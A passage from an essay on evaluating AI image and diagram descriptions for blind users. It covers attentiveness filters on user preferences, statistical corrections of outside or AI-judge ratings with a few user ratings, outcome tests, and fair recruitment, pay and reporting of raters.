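A developer could use a few sessions that pair a blind person with a sighted partner to learn what blind people ask about, then turn their questions into a checklist for a larger number of sighted raters. To evaluate an AI system, the pair could start with the system's description of a picture. The blind partner could then criticise that description without waiting for the sighted partner to write one.

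### Letting users find problems and experts fix them

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), GPT-4o mini simplified summaries of computer science papers for people in other fields. Members of that audience, from other sciences and engineering, compared each simplified summary with the original and marked the sentences and phrases they found difficult. Computer scientists then used those marks to edit the summaries.

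In 92 comparisons, the readers found the simplified version easier to understand 73 times and simpler 70 times. They thought the original sounded more natural 14 times and had no preference on naturalness 42 times.

The computer scientists finished editing 47 summaries. Their versions were at school grade 13.0 by a standard readability formula, compared with 12.1 for GPT-4o mini's. In one summary, the model had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary" and "syntactic information" to "grammar information". The expert restored both original terms.

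The experts may have been right to restore the technical terms, since the guidelines told them to keep such terms where accuracy required it. But "computer-based dictionary" is easier for a biologist than "computational lexicon", and the expert who restored the harder term was an outsider in judging difficulty. Im and Färber checked the edited versions with automatic metrics but did not show them to the intended readers, and readability formulas can't settle whether those versions were too hard.

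The obvious remedy is to add a third step where readers from other fields compare the experts' version with the model's. If they find the experts' version harder to understand, the experts could keep the technical terms and explain them. This would require another round of recruitment, but without it experts would make the final judgment instead of the intended readers.

### Collecting choices from people who use the product

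Developers can also collect preferences during ordinary use. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The labels cost very little, and the person giving them knows what she meant to ask. However, some users click at random to dismiss the comparison.

*Users as Annotators* proposes a way to detect them. The two answers come from models of different strength, so a careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one does. If m is how often a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model's answer, and a is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

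P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

With m = 0.74, a user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. A user who clicks at random chooses it half the time, which gives an attentiveness of 0. The method estimates attentiveness from each user's past choices and discards the least attentive users before training.

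The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, who made 50 choices each. A reward model decided which answer an attentive user would pick. When a language model was trained on only the most attentive 80% of users, its win rate against its original version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when it was trained on all users.

All the attentive users in the test had the same taste because one reward model generated all their choices, so the test could not show what the filter does to careful people with unusual needs. Suppose a blind user reads every answer closely but picks the stronger model's answers only 55% of the time, because those answers often refer to colours or layout. The formula gives her an attentiveness of 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.2, and the filter would probably discard her choices. A user who prefers the weaker model's answers more than half the time gets the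 lowest possible score, however consistent she is.

The diagram study suggests that this could happen. Its BLV teachers rated the smaller trained models above the larger ones, so a developer who assumed the larger model was stronger would have classed the teachers as careless. *Users as Annotators* also proposes estimating m from a few dozen choices by engineers or language experts. These people may be outside the target population, in which case their preferences would define what counts as a careful choice.

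The paper notes that an attentive user with weak preferences can look exactly like a careless user with strong ones. A user with preference strength m = 0.6 and attentiveness a = 1 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, as does one with m = 1 and a = 0.2. The paper proposes grouping users by background and assuming that m is the same for everyone in a group. To group blind users this way, the developer would again have to know who is blind.

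Repeating a comparison a few days later would separate the two kinds of user more directly, since a careful user with unusual needs will tend to make the same choice again. The paper describes such checks as impractical because a company can't require its users to repeat a task. However, the company could pay a small group of volunteers to do so.

Even a perfect filter would miss people who have stopped using the product. If a chatbot's interface works badly with a screen reader, few blind users will stay to choose between its answers, and those who do are likely to be unusually skilled or patient.

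### Why reweighting needs some target users

A developer with a large set of outside ratings may hope to correct it by giving some raters more weight. Pollsters do this when a survey reaches too few young people. They multiply each person's answer by

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If half of a product's readers are blind but only 5% of its raters are, each blind rater gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, and each sighted rater gets 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted average then represents the readership, although it depends heavily on the few blind raters.

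If all the readers are blind, the sighted raters get a weight of 0 and the estimate is the blind raters' average. In a panel of 100 raters, only five would be blind, and their average would typically be off by 0.45 points if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If there were no blind raters, the formula would divide by zero.

Weighting sighted workers' ratings by other traits, such as age or education, does not correct the mismatch. In the introductory example, sighted workers gave the gazebo description an average of 4.1, and blind readers would have given it 2.5. Suppose the younger sighted workers averaged 4.0 and the older ones 4.2. Any weighting of those two groups gives a result between 4.0 and 4.2, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

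### Correcting many outside ratings with a few from users

Outside ratings become more useful when users rate some of the same outputs. The developer can measure the gap on those outputs and apply it to the rest:

estimate = outsiders' average + average of (user's rating − outsider's rating)

A difference estimator adjusts outsiders' average rating by the gap between outsiders' and users' ratings of a shared sample. Suppose outsiders rate 1,000 descriptions that no user has seen, and both groups rate another 50. If outsiders average 4.1 on the 1,000, and users score the shared 50 an average of 1.6 points lower than outsiders do, the estimated user average for the 1,000 is 2.5.

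The estimate is correct on average, however biased the outsiders are, because their average is the users' average plus the gap, and the second term subtracts the gap. This works only if the 50 descriptions are a random sample of the whole set. If the developer gives users the easiest ones to save them time, the gap on those may differ from the gap on the rest.

To find how precise the estimate is, suppose both groups' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7. The outsiders' average over 1,000 descriptions has a variance of 1/1,000, or 0.001. For a description that both groups rated, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of

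1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6

The average of 50 such differences has a variance of 0.6 / 50, or 0.012. The two parts come from different descriptions, so their variances add up to 0.013. The average of the users' 50 ratings alone would have a variance of 1 / 50, or 0.020. Reaching a variance of 0.013 with user ratings alone would take 1 / 0.013, or about 77, descriptions, so adding the outside ratings reduces the variance as much as about 27 more user-rated descriptions would.

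If the correlation is only 0.3, the differences have a variance of 1.4 and the total variance is 0.029, so the developer would do better to ignore the outsiders' ratings. In this example, those ratings help only if the correlation is above about 0.53. In the image study, sighted and BLV raters' average scores for overall quality correlated at about 0.5, which would give a total variance of 0.021, slightly worse than ignoring the outside ratings.

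A small change removes that risk. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the cheaper ratings by a number λ in both terms:

estimate = λ × outsiders' average + average of (user's rating − λ × outsider's rating)

This is the difference estimator when λ = 1 and the users' average when λ = 0. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average because the second term subtracts, on average, what the first term adds. With n shared descriptions, N others and equal standard deviations, the variance is smallest when λ is the correlation divided by (1 + n/N), so the outsiders count for less when the correlation is weak.

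| Correlation between groups | Variance with λ = 1 | Variance with the best λ | User-rated descriptions it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 94 |

The last column uses the best λ and compares with the 50 descriptions that users rated. The developer has to estimate the correlation from those 50, so the real gain will be a little smaller.

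This technique is called prediction-powered inference. Researchers developed it to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, and now use it to correct AI judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) treats the AI judge as biased and uses a small set of human labels to measure its error. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies a closely related method to win rates between two models, so developers who collect pairwise choices can also use it. The algebra is the same when the cheap ratings come from sighted crowdworkers instead of an AI judge.

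The result is only as good as the ratings the developer treats as correct. If sighted people supply those ratings, the method will remove the AI judge's differences from sighted people but keep the misjudgments they share about what blind readers need.

Adding outside ratings also improves the estimate only up to a limit. With an unlimited number of them, the estimate is as precise as one based on 1 / (1 − correlation²) times as many user ratings. At a correlation of 0.7 this multiplier is about 1.96, so outside ratings can at most nearly double the effective number of user ratings. At 0.5, they can add at most a third.

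Outside ratings may also cost more than they save. The diagram study paid roughly 20 cents for a sighted annotator's ratings of a description and $1 for a BLV teacher's. At those prices, 1,050 outside ratings would cost $210 and, with the best λ, save the developer only $44, the price of 44 user ratings. The method makes sense if the outside ratings already exist, if an AI judge can produce them for a fraction of a cent, or if the developer can't find more users at a reasonable price. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected AI judge is more precise than human ratings alone only under some conditions.

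Developers comparing two systems need to correct each system's scores separately. In the earlier reversal example, outsiders put system A ahead by 0.30 points and users put B ahead by 0.30. Users rate A's outputs 0.30 lower than outsiders do and B's outputs 0.30 higher. A developer who averaged the gap between user and outsider ratings over all the outputs would get zero and still rank A first. Separate corrections would, on average, put B first. With 50 shared outputs per system, a correlation of 0.7 and λ = 1, the corrected difference has a standard error of 0.16, so a true lead of 0.30 would be slightly less than two standard errors.

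The number of users matters as well as the number of ratings. The calculations above treat each rating as independent, but some people give higher scores than others. Suppose such differences between users account for a quarter of the total variance. If 50 users rate one description each, the variance of their average is still 0.020. If five users rate ten each, it is 0.25/5 + 0.75/50, or 0.065. More outside ratings can't reduce the 0.05 that comes from having only five users.

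Developers can sometimes use a small budget better by choosing which outputs users rate. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) collects more human labels where the cheap predictions are least certain. A developer could similarly have users rate more of the descriptions that outsiders disagree about. Every description must still have some chance of being selected, and the estimate must give more weight to the kinds that users seldom rate. Because outsiders can all make the same mistake, the developer shouldn't treat their agreement as a sign that a description needs few user ratings.

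### Testing what users can do

All of these designs depend on opinions. Outcome tests, such as the comprehension questions used for simplified text, do not.

The diagram study could have included an outcome test with little extra work. Its diagrams came from a dataset with about 15,000 multiple-choice questions, and Kang and colleagues counted 9,708 that made sense by themselves. Having blind pupils answer some of these questions after listening to a description would have tested the BLV teachers' predictions about which descriptions were useful.

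Such a test needs a group of pupils who answer without a description, because the diagrams cover school science and some pupils may already know the answers. If pupils score 65% with a description and 63% without, the description has added very little, even though 65% looks respectable.

It also needs many answers, about 350 per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct. If each pupil answered 20 questions, that would take 18 pupils per system, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same pupil tend to be alike. Researchers could reduce the number by giving each pupil descriptions from both systems, for different diagrams.

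Sighted people can still help evaluate AI descriptions of diagrams for blind pupils. They can write the test questions and check the answers against the diagram. Sighted pupils who hear only the description could take the same test, and researchers could use the scores of a smaller number of blind pupils to correct the sighted pupils' scores. This would work only if the questions were difficult enough for both groups.

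A test can miss problems that its questions don't cover. For example, a system could score well by packing every possible answer into a description so long and tedious that no pupil would choose to hear it. A developer might therefore choose two or three systems based on users' ratings, test those, and then ask the pupils which one they would want to keep using.

### Recruiting, paying and describing the raters

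How researchers recruit users determines which users they hear from. Kang and colleagues wrote to schools for the blind and got experienced teachers. Muehlbradt and Kane used campus email lists and word of mouth, and all their blind participants had a degree and were proficient with a screen reader. Neither sample would show how well a description works for someone who lost their sight last year and is still learning to use a screen reader. Also recruiting through rehabilitation services, local groups and schools would bring in a wider range of people.

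Blind raters need a rating form that works with a screen reader. A blind colleague who tries the form can find problems such as unlabelled fields within minutes. Raters should also be able to use their own equipment. Four of the six blind participants in the captioning study brought their own laptops, with the software and settings they were used to.

Paying evaluators by the hour is usually fairer than paying them per item. The diagram study gave each BLV teacher at least 80 descriptions, averaging 188 words. Listening to 80 descriptions once at 180 words a minute would take 84 minutes, excluding time to rate them, while someone listening at double speed would need 42. If both earned the same amount per description, the slower listener's hourly pay could be little more than half the faster listener's. Paying per description also gives slower listeners a reason to leave, and they may be the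 people whose views are hardest to get.

Readers of a published evaluation can judge whether its raters suited the task if it discloses:

- how many raters belonged to the target population, and how the researchers established this;
- whether the others had a relevant role, such as teacher, parent or interpreter;
- what each group saw or heard, including whether sighted raters could see the image;
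- the exact wording of the questions, including whose needs the raters were supposed to consider;
- where the researchers found the raters, how long the work took and what it paid per hour;
- how many people rated each system, as well as how many ratings they gave;
- each group's average scores, and the correlation between groups where they rated the same outputs.

Kang and colleagues describe the BLV teachers' experience, screen readers and age at sight loss. They also report the sighted and BLV teachers' scores separately, so readers can see that the two groups preferred different models. Readers can also see that the paper reports nine sighted teachers in the text but ten in the demographic table.

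The paper gives each BLV teacher's sex, exact age, years of teaching and age at sight loss, so colleagues could probably recognise some of them. With only eight people in a group, readers would learn nearly as much about the sample from age ranges and totals, which would protect the teachers better.
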